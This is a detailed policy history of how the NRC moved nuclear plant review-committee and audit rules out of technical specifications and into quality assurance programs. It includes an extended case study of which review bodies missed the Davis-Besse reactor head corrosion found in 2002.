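Once a detail was in the specifications, the company needed an amendment to change it, however minor the change. In August 1994 Duquesne Light, which ran the two Beaver Valley reactors in Pennsylvania, asked to replace "Vice President, Nuclear Group" with "Senior Vice President, Nuclear Power Division" in numerous places, though the job's duties had not changed. According to NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, the agency notified the state, judged the new title acceptable and issued the amendments a year after the application. The application also covered weightier matters,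 so the title change was probably not the reason it took a year.

The NRC had worried for years about the length of technical specifications. It explained why in a July 1993 policy statement (enclosed with Grimes, 1994). Since 1969 the specifications had come to include nearly every NRC requirement for running a reactor, partly because nobody had defined what belonged in them. Applications to amend them had increased several-fold. The NRC believed this drew attention away from the requirements that mattered most, with an "adverse but unquantifiable" effect on safety.

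The NRC had proposed a fix for the problem in 1982, which was to divide the specifications into two classes and let licensees change the less important class, within limits, without prior approval. It deferred the idea because it had trouble defining the classes and had more urgent licensing work.

### The "immediate threat" test

The 1993 policy statement has four criteria for deciding which operating conditions must stay in the license. They cover instruments that warn of damage to the reactor's cooling system, starting conditions that the accident analyses assume, equipment that limits the harm from an accident, and other equipment that experience or risk analysis has shown to be important. In July 1995 the NRC wrote these criteria into section 50.36.

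The criteria cover equipment and starting conditions, so they don't really fit a committee. For administrative rules, NRC staff relied on a standard from a 1979 licensing decision about the Trojan plant in Oregon. Under that standard, technical specifications are for rigid conditions needed to prevent an event "giving rise to an immediate threat to the public health and safety".

No review committee could pass that test, because the harm from a weak committee usually builds up slowly. At Millstone, for example, the onsite committee missed a fault in a cooling system for six years. NRC staff still saw value in the reviews. In the model evaluation that Dorman circulated, they described reviews and audits as a way to give senior managers assessments of the plant and recommend improvements. But they concluded that the committee rules did not have to be in the license, because the quality assurance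 program and the regulations behind it would control those rules well enough.

This is reasonable if the new controls are nearly as strong as the old ones. A few commenters on the policy statement thought they would not be, and worried that relocated requirements would be harder to enforce. The NRC largely agreed, acknowledging that some requirements would move to less directly enforceable documents that licensees could change without prior approval. But it considered this level of control proportionate to the requirements' importance for safety.

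### What licensees could move

The December 1995 letter was Administrative Letter 95-06, or NRC's *Relocation of Technical Specification Administrative Controls Related to Quality Assurance* (1995). It was advice on how to apply for an amendment, and no licensee had to act on it. It covered four groups of rules, each with its own conditions:

- **Independent safety engineering groups.** The quality assurance program had to describe the group's functions in about as much detail as the license had.
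- **Reviews and audits, including the committees.** The licensee could move the text word for word. Alternatively, it could describe its review and audit organizations and cite an industry standard, such as ANSI N18.7, that explicitly duplicated the license text.
- **Review of procedures.** The licensee had to commit to an accepted standard and carry over any rules of its own that the standard did not duplicate.
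- **Records.** These rules could move too, and a citation was enough where a standard already duplicated them.

The NRC told licensees more than once that its review would be simpler if they moved the rules without changing them. A company in a hurry therefore had a good reason to keep the wording as it was, at least until the NRC approved the amendment.

Audit schedules were the main exception. A licensee could replace fixed intervals with a schedule based on performance, so that auditors visited a well-run department less often. But no interval could exceed two years, the limit in ANSI N18.7. Some audits had to stay on their existing schedules. These included audits whose timing a regulation sets, such as those of emergency and security plans, and the fire protection audits that outside consultants carried out every three years. Annual fire protection audits could be spaced up to 24 months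 apart if performance reviews justified it. In the letter, the NRC required people from outside the company only for the three-yearly fire audits.

Which document the rules moved to also mattered. Dorman's model evaluation used a real request from Detroit Edison, made in December 1994 for its Fermi 2 plant in Michigan. The company had proposed moving the rules for its safety engineering group into the safety analysis report, but NRC staff wanted them in the quality assurance program. In the safety analysis report, changes to the group would have come under section 50.59, which judges changes by their effect on the likelihood and consequences of accidents and equipment failures. A company that wanted four engineers instead of five could argue that no accident would become measurably more likely. In the quality assurance program, dropping an engineer would weaken the company's commitment, which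 is much easier to see than a change in accident risk.

The model also contains bracketed notes in which NRC reviewers questioned the draft. One reviewer doubted that ANSI N18.7 matched the plant's existing rules on procedures point for point, and thought the company would probably have to add something about temporary changes. A company that replaced its own clause with a citation could accidentally lose a detail, so someone had to compare the two texts line by line.

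### The test for later changes

After the move, section 50.54(a) governed any further changes to the committee rules. The NRC had adopted this section in January 1983 because some licensees, without telling the agency, had changed their quality assurance programs so much that the programs were no longer acceptable.

The rule lets a licensee make a change without first submitting it to the NRC if the change doesn't reduce a commitment that the NRC has accepted. The licensee reports the change later, with its periodic update of the safety analysis report. If the change does reduce such a commitment, the licensee must first send the NRC the affected pages, the reason for the change, and its basis for concluding that the program still meets the NRC's quality assurance criteria and the company's earlier commitments. Under the 1999 version of the rule, the change counts as accepted when the NRC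 accepts it in writing or 60 days after the submission, whichever comes first.

A license amendment needed NRC action to take effect, but a reduction in commitment took effect after 60 days if the NRC did nothing. The NRC could take much longer over a large request, though. Nuclear Management Company waited about 15 months for approval of the common program for Palisades and its other stations.

The rule works well for simple cases like raising or lowering an onsite committee's quorum, where it is clear whether the change is a reduction. It is harder to apply if, for example, an offsite board that meets four times a year for one day each time wants to meet twice a year for three days. The board would spend six days a year on the plant instead of four, but problems could wait twice as long for its attention. The NRC and the company might well disagree about whether that is a reduction, and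 such disagreements were one of the industry's main complaints.

### The 1995 petition and the 1999 rule

In June 1995, six months before the administrative letter, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) petitioned the NRC to replace the test. NEI wanted licensees to judge changes to their quality assurance programs under section 50.59, as they already did for changes to the plant. They would then need NRC approval only if a change affected the technical specifications or involved an unreviewed safety question.

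NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) gives NEI's reasons. NEI said that the NRC sometimes required prior approval whether or not a change mattered for safety, and that the resulting reviews cost the industry more than $1 million a year. It also argued that some companies put off improvements because getting approval took so much work. NEI thought approval should not be needed for changes such as reorganizations and less frequent audits or reviews where the effect on safety was minimal.

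The cost was roughly $10,000 per reactor per year, which was small for an industry with about a hundred reactors. The argument about improvements was better, if the companies had real improvements in mind. But a company that only wanted to strengthen its committee did not need the petition. According to *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Travers, 1998), the existing rule already allowed safety upgrades without approval. Travers was the NRC's executive director for operations, and the paper presented his staff's analysis to the commissioners.

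The NRC received letters from 17 commenters. The eleven from NEI and licensees supported the petition, and the other six, from individuals, opposed it. Two of those six individuals worked in the nuclear field. The opponents argued, among other things, that companies should not have such broad authority, that aging plants needed more quality control, and that nobody had a good way to measure the effects of the changes. One feared that companies would sacrifice safety to save money on staff.

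The NRC agreed that the old test was too strict but refused to use section 50.59. An engineer can estimate how a new valve affects the chance that a cooling system will fail, but nobody had a method for doing this with a change in training or organization. Travers's staff thought that the 50.59 criteria would let companies make harmful changes without NRC approval, such as making quality inspectors less independent.

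This was the right decision for the committees. Under section 50.59, a licensee that wanted to remove both outside members from its offsite board could have truthfully said that it had calculated no increase in accident frequency, because no such calculation exists. That might have been enough to go ahead with the change.

Instead, the NRC listed six kinds of change that would no longer count as reductions in commitment. From April 1999 a licensee could, without prior approval:

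- adopt a newer quality assurance standard that the NRC had approved;
- use an alternative or exception that the NRC had already approved in a written safety evaluation, if the reasons for the approval also applied to its own plant;
- replace specific job titles with general ones that made the function clear;
- replace detailed organization charts with general charts or descriptions;
- delete text that repeated a standard or NRC guide to which it was committed;
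- reorganize, as long as the people responsible for quality assurance kept their authority and enough independence from cost and schedule.

The NRC called these changes administrative and routine. That is fair for changes to titles and organization charts, but adopting an exception approved for another plant can be more significant. If the NRC approves a looser review arrangement at one company, a second company may be able to adopt it without asking the NRC, because the second company decides for itself whether the reasons for the approval apply to it. The NRC limited this somewhat by requiring that the exception have been approved in a written safety evaluation. Before 1997, the NRC's approval letters for quality assurance changes had not explained its reasoning, so a licensee could not simply borrow from those.

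The table applies the rules to four changes that a company might want to make to its committees.

| Proposed change | If the rule is in the technical specifications | If it is in the quality assurance program, after 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the chairman's job a general title | License amendment | No prior approval |
| Add two outside members | License amendment | No prior approval |
| Cut the quorum from five to four | License amendment | NRC approval, as a reduction in commitment |
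| Copy a review arrangement approved for another plant | License amendment | No prior approval, if there is a written safety evaluation and its reasons apply |

The NRC planned a second rule that would have given companies more freedom in exchange for closer monitoring of their programs. Travers's staff suggested letting a licensee revise its program without approval if the result still met the regulations and continued to carry out safety functions moved from the technical specifications, and they gave safety review committees as an example. The NRC never issued that rule. NEI told the agency in August 2000 that further changes were unnecessary, and the NRC ended the project that December, according to NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000). The committees went without a protection that would have named them, but they also avoided a much looser test for changes, which was probably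 good for them on balance.

### From license text to company commitment at two plants

Duquesne Light's 1994 application for Beaver Valley also covered the clause that listed the required audits and how often each was due. The company asked for a 25 percent grace period on all the intervals, which would have allowed a two-year interval to stretch to 30 months, and for changes to the fire protection audits. It withdrew both requests in May 1995.

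| Part of the clause | What happened in August 1995 | What governed later changes |
|---|---|---|
| List of required audits | Most stayed in the license, and the company added two | License amendment |
| How often most of them took place | Moved to the safety analysis report, as part of the quality assurance program, with a two-year maximum | Section 50.54(a) |
| Audits of the emergency and security plans | Moved to those plans | Separate rules for each plan |
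| Fire protection audits | No change | License amendment |

The added audits covered the manual for calculating radiation doses outside the plant and the program for processing radioactive waste. For three groups of audits that had been on shorter schedules, the company could now leave up to two years between audits. The NRC accepted this because the company had committed to set the intervals according to each activity's importance for safety. The company could then lengthen or shorten an interval within the two-year limit without an amendment, but going beyond two years would have been a reduction in commitment.

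A later revision could weaken the commitment to an offsite committee, as one did at Palisades with NRC approval in 2005. That revision preserved the subjects of review better than the committee's formal role. The plant nevertheless has an offsite board today.

The safety engineering groups were in a weaker position, since they had no equally long tradition behind them. Davis-Besse, for one, disbanded its group.

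### What the public lost

Marvin Lewis of Philadelphia objected to this kind of relocation before most of it had happened. He was responding to two NRC letters about changes to technical specifications, one of which recommended moving the rules for emergency and security plans, including their periodic reviews. He wrote to the NRC's chairman that if operating limits moved to the safety analysis report, licensees could change them without applying for an amendment, and interested people would lose the chance to intervene. His argument applied at least as well to the committee rules.

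Grimes replied for the NRC in February 1994 that established processes would control the relocated requirements, that section 50.59 would identify changes to the plant that needed approval, and that NRC inspectors would monitor procedures outside the specifications. This addressed Lewis's worry about unchecked changes. Grimes also wrote that the agency shared Lewis's concern about public participation and welcomed comments "as public notices are issued." But he did not answer Lewis's point that without a license amendment there would be no notice to comment on.

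NRC staff even seem to have seen the lack of a hearing as a benefit. One of their 1995 questions about NEI's petition, recorded in Travers's paper, was about safety review committees and other functions that had moved out of the technical specifications. The staff asked whether using section 50.59 would "negate the administrative and regulatory advantage" of moving them, since changes to the specifications and unreviewed safety questions both carried an opportunity for a hearing.

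It is hard to say how much people would have used that opportunity, since few would probably go to a hearing about a quorum. At Beaver Valley, nobody commented on the NRC's proposed finding that the amendments posed no significant hazard, and the state official had nothing to add. Having the rules in the license also did not make the committees effective. Peach Bottom had committees under such rules throughout the years when its operators slept on duty.

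For job titles and audit schedules, the public lost very little, and the companies and the NRC saved a lot of work. The objection is stronger when a company wants to replace an offsite board with its own staff. A former employee or a state inspector may know why the board was useful, and would want to tell the NRC before it decides. The NRC could hear from them without bringing back full hearings by publishing each proposed reduction that affects a review committee and accepting comments for 30 days. That would still leave it a month to decide within the 60-day limit.

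### The industry's plan to drop the requirement

In 2016 NEI went further with Efficiency Bulletin 16-23, the proposal on offsite review committees mentioned earlier. In the first of three phases, a company removes the formal licensing requirement for its offsite committee. In the other two, it scales the committee down or up to what INPO's standard for independent oversight of nuclear operations requires. NEI argues that companies could then plan the committee's work better and direct it where it is most useful.

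This argument has some merit. A board with a fixed list of subjects may spend a morning on routine license amendments when it would rather ask why maintenance is late. A companion bulletin, NEI's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, proposes removing redundant corporate oversight while keeping the best amount of outside perspective. Events at Millstone give some support for removing redundant oversight. Three sets of reviewers there reported the same unresolved battery calculations, but management still did not fix them, and a fourth set of reviewers would probably have made no difference.

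But Millstone's reviewers were not entirely redundant, because the later reports showed that management had ignored the earlier ones. That was more worrying than the calculations themselves. A company that cuts duplicate reviews should make sure someone still checks what happened to old findings.

The bigger difficulty is enforcement. As long as the requirement is in the license or the quality assurance program, the NRC can cite a company that stops holding meetings. If the only standard is INPO's, the company has to satisfy only INPO, which cannot issue violations. INPO can still put strong pressure on a company in private, but its warnings to Philadelphia Electric's executives before the 1987 shutdown had little effect.

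For most companies, the first phase would also need the NRC's agreement. If the rule is still in the technical specifications, removing it requires an amendment. If it is in the quality assurance program, removing it appears to be a reduction in commitment, unless the company can rely on one of the 1999 exceptions. If the NRC approved one company's request with a written safety evaluation, other companies might be able to make the same change without asking. It is unclear how many licensees have acted on the bulletin, or whether the NRC has approved a request based on it.

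A better version would keep one short requirement in the quality assurance program. The company would need an offsite board that has a majority of members from outside the plant, holds a minimum number of meetings, and sends a report to someone above the plant's management. The company could decide everything else. That would give it most of the flexibility NEI wants and leave the NRC a requirement to enforce.

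### Where the rules stand in 2026

The obligations for both committees still come from each licensee's own commitments, so they vary by plant, depending on what the licensee committed to and which document contains the commitment. The NRC must approve a reduction in a commitment whether it is in the license or the quality assurance program, but the public can request a hearing only if the change requires a license amendment.

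The chance to seek a hearing is also changing. In Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, which led to the new hearing rules mentioned earlier. According to National Law Review, they apply to proceedings that the NRC announces on or after December 3, 2026. They set strict deadlines for completing hearings and reduce the documents that participants must disclose. The NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by people who are not lawyers, which could have kept out individuals who cannot afford a lawyer. So if a licensee asks to remove committee rules from its technical specifications, opponents can seek a hearing, but they will have to prepare their case quickly.

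Changes to quality assurance are at an earlier stage. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that the first major reactor rule the NRC completed under the order, in October 2026, covers the use of data from government demonstration reactors in commercial license applications. The quality assurance changes are part of a 553-page package of 17 sets of changes that the NRC proposed in July. Power Magazine describes a voluntary "Appendix T" that would be an alternative to Appendix B, the 18 quality assurance criteria that have applied since 1970. Under Appendix T, the amount of control would depend on how important each piece of equipment is for safety, and the NRC could drop its oversight of suppliers where appropriate.

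Appendix T would not by itself cancel any plant's committee. Companies that stay with Appendix B would keep their existing commitments until they changed them under section 50.54(a) or by amendment. The effect could be greater at new plants, which have no earlier commitments. Whether a plant licensed under Appendix T has an offsite board may depend on the NRC staff's accompanying guidance and on what the company is willing to commit to.

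## Davis-Besse, 2002: what each review body saw before the corrosion was found

On March 5, 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the steel head that covers the reactor. NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* compares its size to a football. The hole had not caused an accident or affected how the plant ran. But at that spot, the reactor's water was held in only by a thin steel lining that was not designed to hold pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue in the US commercial nuclear industry since Three Mile Island.

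The licensee, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company (FENOC), had an offsite board, a quality assurance staff and, until 2000, an independent safety engineering group. All three looked at signs of leaking reactor water before 2002, and NRC inspectors saw many of the same signs.

### How boric acid ate through the head

The reactor vessel head is a dome 18 feet across and more than 6 inches thick that is bolted to the vessel. It has 69 tubes, called nozzles, passing through it, most of them for the mechanisms that move the control rods. The dome is made of steel that rusts, with a stainless steel lining on the inside.

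The water in this type of reactor contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. The lining protects the dome from the acid, but at Davis-Besse three nozzles had cracked all the way through. Water leaked out onto unlined steel, and the acid corroded it.

Howard Bergendahl, the plant's vice president, sent the NRC the company's first full investigation in *Confirmatory Action Letter Response* (2002). The cavity was about 6.6 inches long and 4 to 5 inches across at its widest, and the lining below it was about 0.3 inches thick on average. According to GAO, the lining had a slight bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and if the emergency systems had also failed, the fuel would probably have melted.

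The company had shut the plant down to look for cracked nozzles and thought it might find some, but it did not expect a cavity. Workers found the cavity "by chance" while repairing a nozzle, according to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*.

Jack Grobe, who chaired the NRC's oversight panel for the plant, told the company at an August 2002 meeting that the industry had long known that metal cracks and that boric acid is corrosive (NRC, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Public Meeting*, 2002). In his view, the real cause was that the damage had gone unchecked for years.

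### Warning signs from 1996 to 2001

Insulation and a support structure covered the head, and staff inspected and cleaned it through openings of about 5 by 7 inches. But leaking reactor water also leaves traces elsewhere, because it turns to steam and releases fine particles of boric acid into the air of the containment building. At Davis-Besse, the particles settled on the fins of the building's air coolers and clogged the filters of the radiation monitors, which sample the air to detect leaks.

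The table draws on an NRC task force report and FENOC's slides from the August meeting, *Management and Human Performance Root Causes* (2002).

| Date | What people at the plant saw | What the plant did or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 outage | Mounds of boric acid on the head | Left the head uncleaned; closed the report after two years and nine months |
| 1998 outage | An uneven layer over most of the head, with several fist-sized lumps | Cleaned only part of it |
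| September 1998 | Missing nuts on the pressurizer spray valve, where boric acid had corroded the fasteners | Investigated the valve several times and trained staff |
| November 1998 to May 1999 | Air coolers that needed cleaning 17 times, after more than six years without any cleaning | Mainly blamed leaking relief valves |
| From late 1998 | Monitor filters that clogged within days or weeks instead of lasting a month | Changed the filters more often |
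| May to November 1999 | Rust in the filters, which a laboratory thought came from a small steam leak | Blamed an inspection powder and other equipment; installed four air filters |
| April 2000 outage | Large deposits on the head and a "lava-like" flow out of the openings | Blamed leaking flanges; washed the head with water |
| July to November 2001 | A fluctuating, then rising, leak rate; saturated radiation detectors | Failed to find the leak; removed the detectors' iodine cartridges |

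The relief valves were a plausible explanation at first. In October 1998 the plant had changed their discharge piping in a way that released any leakage straight into the containment air. The plant reversed the change in May 1999, but the symptoms continued, so it needed another explanation. The leak rate fell but stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 gallons a minute (roughly 140 to 430 gallons a day), compared with a normal rate of less than 0.1. The coolers needed cleaning another 11 times before February 2002.

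The flange theory was also weak. The flanges were joints in the control rod mechanisms above the head, and some had leaked in earlier years. But the task force noted that the plant had found no leaking flanges in the 1996 outage and only minor leakage in 1998, so flange leaks could hardly account for the deposits.

The spray valve should have made the staff more suspicious of boric acid, which had already damaged steel at their own plant. The NRC sanctioned the company over the valve in August 1999 (Lochbaum, 2016, *Davis-Besse Leaked Reactor Cooling Water, Again*). The company's training afterward covered the signs of corrosion and included a test question on them. Some people who took the training still did not understand that red or brown boric acid meant rusting steel, and some who later helped clean the head had not taken it.

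Staff also thought cracked nozzles were unlikely because their plant was relatively new. They knew that nozzles would crack eventually, but expected other plants to see it first. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC responded by saying the company had been in "complete denial".

### Quality assurance and the 2000 head cleaning

At the August 2002 meeting, Lew Myers, FENOC's chief operating officer, described what the quality assurance staff had told management in 1999: its investigations into the causes of problems were not very good, the same problems kept coming back, and nobody was tracking trends. "As a senior team we didn't do much with that," Myers said, according to the NRC transcript.

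This accurately described how the plant was handling the leak. Its staff repeatedly cleaned the coolers and changed the filters without establishing why they had to. A manager who took the finding seriously could have asked for a list of the jobs the plant repeated most often, and the coolers would have been near the top.

Auditors did a much worse job the next year, when they assessed how well the plant was controlling boric acid corrosion during the April 2000 outage. Their summary listed "aggressive cleaning of boric acid accumulation" from the head as a strength, and they praised the engineers' "noteworthy persistence" in getting the head thoroughly clean.

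The quality assurance auditors told the NRC task force that they had based their conclusion on a condition report, the form on which the plant records a problem and its response. They had not looked at the head or the videotapes of it, and they had not watched the cleaning. One tape, which plant staff made on April 17, 2000, before the cleaning, showed significant deposits.

Auditors can't watch every job in an outage, so they normally check many of them by reading the record. But a condition report is the plant's own account of the work. An auditor who relies on it can confirm only that someone recorded the head as clean, not that it was clean. Readers of the summary had no way to tell which of these the auditors had confirmed, so a senior manager or a member of the offsite board would reasonably have thought that an independent person had checked the head itself.

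FENOC's investigators later found little evidence that quality assurance had been involved in the boric acid problem, and described its written findings as of mixed quality. The two audits support that assessment, since the department correctly criticized the plant's habits in 1999 but then failed to recognize them in the most important job.

### The safety engineering group

Davis-Besse set up its independent safety engineering group after losing the backup water supply to its steam generators in 1985. The group first reported to the nuclear engineering manager, whose department's work it might have to criticize. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had wanted such groups to report to an offsite official. In 1993 the company moved the group under the director of nuclear assurance.

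On August 16, 1999, the group issued a memo concluding that the plant's overall response to the leak had been appropriate. The group also said there was a general lack of ownership of the procedure for managing leaks, and it questioned how the plant had classified the leak rate and what action should have followed. A busy manager could easily have stopped at the word "appropriate" and missed the real problem the group had found.

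The NRC task force found no improvement that resulted from the memo. The plant's next major attempt to find the leak, during the April 2000 outage, was less thorough than the one the group had criticized.

The second example concerns a proposal to modify the structure over the head so that people could reach the head more easily to inspect and clean it. Shortly before the 2000 outage, the plant's twelfth for refueling, someone asked the group whether the plant could delay this work until the fourteenth. The plant refueled about every two years, so the work would have waited until about 2004.

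Mario DeStefano, a quality assurance supervisor on FENOC's investigation team, described the group's answer at the August meeting. He said the engineers were visibly uneasy. They asked whether the plant was sure it couldn't do the work in the twelfth or thirteenth outage, but then agreed that it didn't have to be done right away. Grobe remarked that even this group had a production focus, and DeStefano accepted that this was true in this case.

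That may be a little hard on the engineers. They had no power to order the modification, and without knowing about the cracks they could not have shown that it was urgent. But their agreement helped the managers who wanted the delay, because it let them say that an independent group had no objection. If the engineers had written down why they were uneasy and declined to agree, the managers could still have postponed the work, but only against the group's advice.

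DeStefano said the group did not appear often in the documents his team reviewed. He said it had influenced decisions in earlier years, but by the mid to late 1990s it was agreeing with what the station was doing. He described only the one case in detail, so it is hard to say whether the engineers had become less critical or had looked at fewer serious problems.

FENOC disbanded the group in 2000 and gave its functions to quality assurance. Former members pointed the task force to quality assurance's review of the search for the leak during that year's outage. The review was favorable, although the task force found the search less thorough than before. The engineers who had criticized the 1999 search were better placed to notice the decline because they knew what the plant had done then.

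At another FENOC plant that gave up its group, the company created a board to check the quality of engineering documents. Myers thought this worked even better. But FENOC did not set up such a board at Davis-Besse until 2002, so for about two years the plant had neither a group nor a board.

### What the offsite board heard, and when it visited

FENOC's offsite board, the Company Nuclear Review Board, heard about the air coolers in July 1999. According to the timeline in FENOC's slides, the plant told the board that it would soon be able to run the coolers longer between cleanings because the level of Magnaflux in the air was falling. Magnaflux is a brand of magnetic powder that inspectors use to find cracks in metal, and the plant was blaming it for the rust in the filters.

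As predicted, the plant cleaned the coolers less often. It cleaned them 17 times in the roughly six months before the end of May 1999, but only 11 times in the next 33 months. The more likely reason for the drop was that the plant had just restored the relief valve piping. But a board member who checked a year later would have seen that the prediction was correct, and might have concluded that the plant understood the problem.

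Better evidence came in November 1999, when an independent laboratory reported that the rust probably came from a steam source. If the board had asked in July for the results of any further tests, it would have had a reason to reopen the question at its next meeting. It is unclear whether anyone showed the board the report.

In 2001 the board correctly noted that an active leak of reactor water was fouling the coolers, but the staff already knew this. The task force cited this as an example of reviews that had no effect because the plant was not self-critical.

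To help locate the leak, the board could have asked for a list of every possible source, any evidence that ruled it out, and the date by which the plant would check the rest. The head would have been hard to rule out, given the deposits on it. As far as the task force's account shows, the board's observation did not lead to anything like this, and the plant did not complete a root cause analysis of the cooler cleaning until after the 2002 shutdown began.

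At the August meeting, Myers gave one reason the board might have missed so much. It met regularly but did not usually visit the plant when staff were carrying out programs such as the boric acid inspections, which take place during outages, when everyone is busy. He said this timing was common in the industry, and he was considering bringing some members in during outages to see how well the programs worked.

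This seems to be a large part of the explanation. Nobody can get close to the head while the reactor is running, so a board that comes only between outages has to learn about its condition from documents. After April 2000 those documents included a quality assurance report that praised the cleaning. Two members could have spent a day at the plant during the outage, watched the April 17 tape and asked to see another one made after the cleaning. The visit would have annoyed people who were working long shifts to get the plant running again, but it would not have been a serious burden.

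Myers also said that the company had brought in Darrell Eisenhut, a former senior NRC official, to assess the board, and that it would probably make some changes as a result. He did not describe Eisenhut's conclusions in any detail. His comment about outages came directly afterward and may reflect something in the assessment, but he did not attribute it to Eisenhut.

The company also used a member of the review board, John B. Martin, in its own investigation. Bergendahl's report names him and a representative of INPO as the people who assessed management's decisions. Martin would have known the plant's managers and some of the history, which must have been useful to a team working quickly. But he was not well placed to judge the board's own performance, so a separate assessment by Eisenhut was sensible.

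### How problems could bypass the onsite committee

The onsite committee's role is much less clear. FENOC's slides cover the corrective action program, safety evaluations, technical information and management oversight, but they do not mention the committee. They do show how several problems could have been decided without going to the committee.

Onsite committees normally review 50.59 evaluations. FENOC's investigators found that the company's process for these evaluations contained the necessary elements, but its requirements for detailed analysis had loosened over the years. As a result, staff did not apply the process to the air coolers, the monitor filters or the boric acid on the head. In May 1998 the plant decided to use the leaking spray valve as it was, without a safety evaluation. Without an evaluation, the committee had nothing to review unless a member raised the subject.

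The committee's members were probably in a good position to do so. Department heads would have known that workers kept entering the containment building to clean the coolers while the reactor was running. But FENOC found that Davis-Besse staff treated an issue as minor until someone proved it was serious.

Reviewers could also have learned of the problem through condition reports. FENOC's team examined 22 reports connected with the leak and found that the plant had put them in low categories that did not require a root cause analysis. Most plants have a corrective action review board, a group of managers that checks how staff handle these reports. Steve Loehlein, who led the investigation, said the board at FENOC's Beaver Valley plant met every week and read many of the lower-level reports. He thought the Davis-Besse board met about once a month and looked mainly at the higher-level ones.

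So a low category meant both a shallower investigation and less chance that anyone would notice the category was wrong. The board could have corrected for this by reviewing a few randomly chosen low-category reports each month, especially ones about equipment that had failed before.

Employees could also take concerns to the plant's ombudsman. In 2000 someone raised one about how much of the head the plant had cleaned. The task force thought the concern met the criteria for the ombudsman's program, but the ombudsman apparently did not process it. In 1998 a worker due to repair a cooler's fan motor had asked about the danger of breathing "boron crystal dust". The investigators confirmed that the cooler had boric acid on it but did not identify its source.

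The most important documents of the period were FENOC's letters to the NRC in autumn 2001. In August, after another plant found cracks, the NRC had asked Davis-Besse and similar plants to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FENOC believed its head was safe and sent the NRC evidence to support waiting until its refueling outage at the end of March 2002. The two sides eventually agreed on mid-February.

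Both review bodies had obvious reason to examine these letters. They concerned the main barrier around the reactor's water, and the company was asking for more time based on what it said it knew about the head. A reviewer could have asked how staff had inspected the nozzles in 2000 if boric acid was covering part of the head. It is unclear whether either body reviewed the letters before the company sent them, or whether the onsite committee reviewed the decisions to restart the plant in 1998 and 2000. FENOC concluded that the plant had restarted and run for long periods with some degraded components, but it did not identify who had recommended this.

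### What NRC inspectors knew

The NRC set up its task force mainly to examine its own conduct, and the task force was at least as critical of the NRC as of the company.

At the start of the 2000 outage, the senior resident inspector, who worked at the plant full time, learned of boric acid on the head but did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. Another inspector was at the plant checking welds the week staff made the April 17 videotape. He reviewed a condition report about boric acid hiding the bolts on the head's flange and confirmed that the plant's corrective action was appropriate. He later did not remember seeing boric acid on the head.

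The supervisor at the regional office recorded the cooler cleaning and filter changes many times in his daily logbook between December 1998 and February 2002. He said he normally raised such matters at the region's daily meeting, but most of the senior managers who attended did not remember hearing about them. When he visited the plant, its staff gave him plausible explanations for the leak.

According to GAO, inspectors did not realize that the signs could point to a serious problem, so they did not fully report what they had seen. The NRC also regarded the company as a "good performer", so it did fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. The task force found that the NRC's regional office had been more concerned with other plants. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, complained that the NRC's published assessments of Davis-Besse never mentioned the boric acid in the containment building. Many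 people at the agency did know about it, but nobody combined what each of them knew.

Ideastream Public Media (2002) reported that the NRC had also thought it knew all there was to know about the potential for boric acid corrosion, and the agency had a program for inspecting how plants controlled such corrosion.

The NRC's decision to let the plant run until February 2002 was also poor. The agency had drafted a shutdown order but then accepted the company's proposal, and it gave no written reasons for more than a year. GAO's consultants found that the NRC had underestimated the risk, and even its estimate was above the level it normally accepted.

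### Missing information, weak independence or ignored findings

The reviewers who missed the corrosion didn't know the condition of the bare steel around the leaking nozzles because nobody had seen it, but the plant could have inspected it. FENOC's own investigators concluded that its inspection and corrosion programs would have prevented the serious damage if staff had followed them.

In 2007 the NRC learned that FENOC had commissioned a study from Exponent Failure Analysis Associates for a dispute with its insurer. The study concluded that the large cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks, much faster than FENOC had originally reported. If so, the reviewers of April 2000 could not have found a large cavity, because it had not yet formed.

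FENOC wanted to use the study in an insurance claim, which weakens it as evidence. Even if the study is right about how fast the corrosion progressed, it doesn't excuse much. The rust, the steam leak and the deposits on the head were all there by 2000, and the plant did not know what was under the deposits. In its *Response to Demand for Information* (2007), FENOC still said the root cause was its failure to carry out its boric acid program properly.

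Weak independence explains part of what happened. FENOC found that its bonus scheme rewarded production more than safety at senior levels. The safety engineers agreed to a delay they seem to have had doubts about. But by then their group had reported to the assurance director, rather than to engineering, for about seven years, so a better reporting line was not enough to make them refuse.

The auditors lost their independence in another way. Nobody appears to have pressured them to praise the cleaning, but they took their facts from the people whose work they were checking and ended up with the same opinion of it. The offsite board was in a similar position when it heard about the Magnaflux. A reviewer from outside the company would have had the same difficulty unless they insisted on seeing the head, the tape or the laboratory results themselves.

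The evidence that managers ignored findings is strongest for 1999. Quality assurance told them that the plant kept having the same problems and was not tracking trends, and Myers admitted that the senior team had done little about it. The safety engineers told them that nobody had taken responsibility for the leak procedure, and the task force saw no result from that warning. Managers ignoring findings is a weaker explanation for 2000, when the reviewers told management that the cleaning had gone well.

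If managers had acted on the 1999 finding about trends, someone at the plant would have had to compare the repeated problems. FENOC's investigators did this in 2002, using a single chart to plot the leak rate, the cooler cleanings, the filter changes and the boric acid on the head. The plant already had most of that information by the end of the 2000 outage.

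## Davis-Besse, 2002 to 2009: the restart panel and the ordered outside assessments

Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years after workers found the corrosion. FENOC had to replace the reactor head and convince the NRC that managers would no longer overlook signs of trouble. The plant's existing reviewers had missed the corrosion too, so they could hardly vouch for this change. FENOC therefore created a temporary Restart Overview Panel, and the NRC set up a separate oversight panel. After the restart, outside organizations assessed the plant for five years under an NRC order.

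### The company's restart panel

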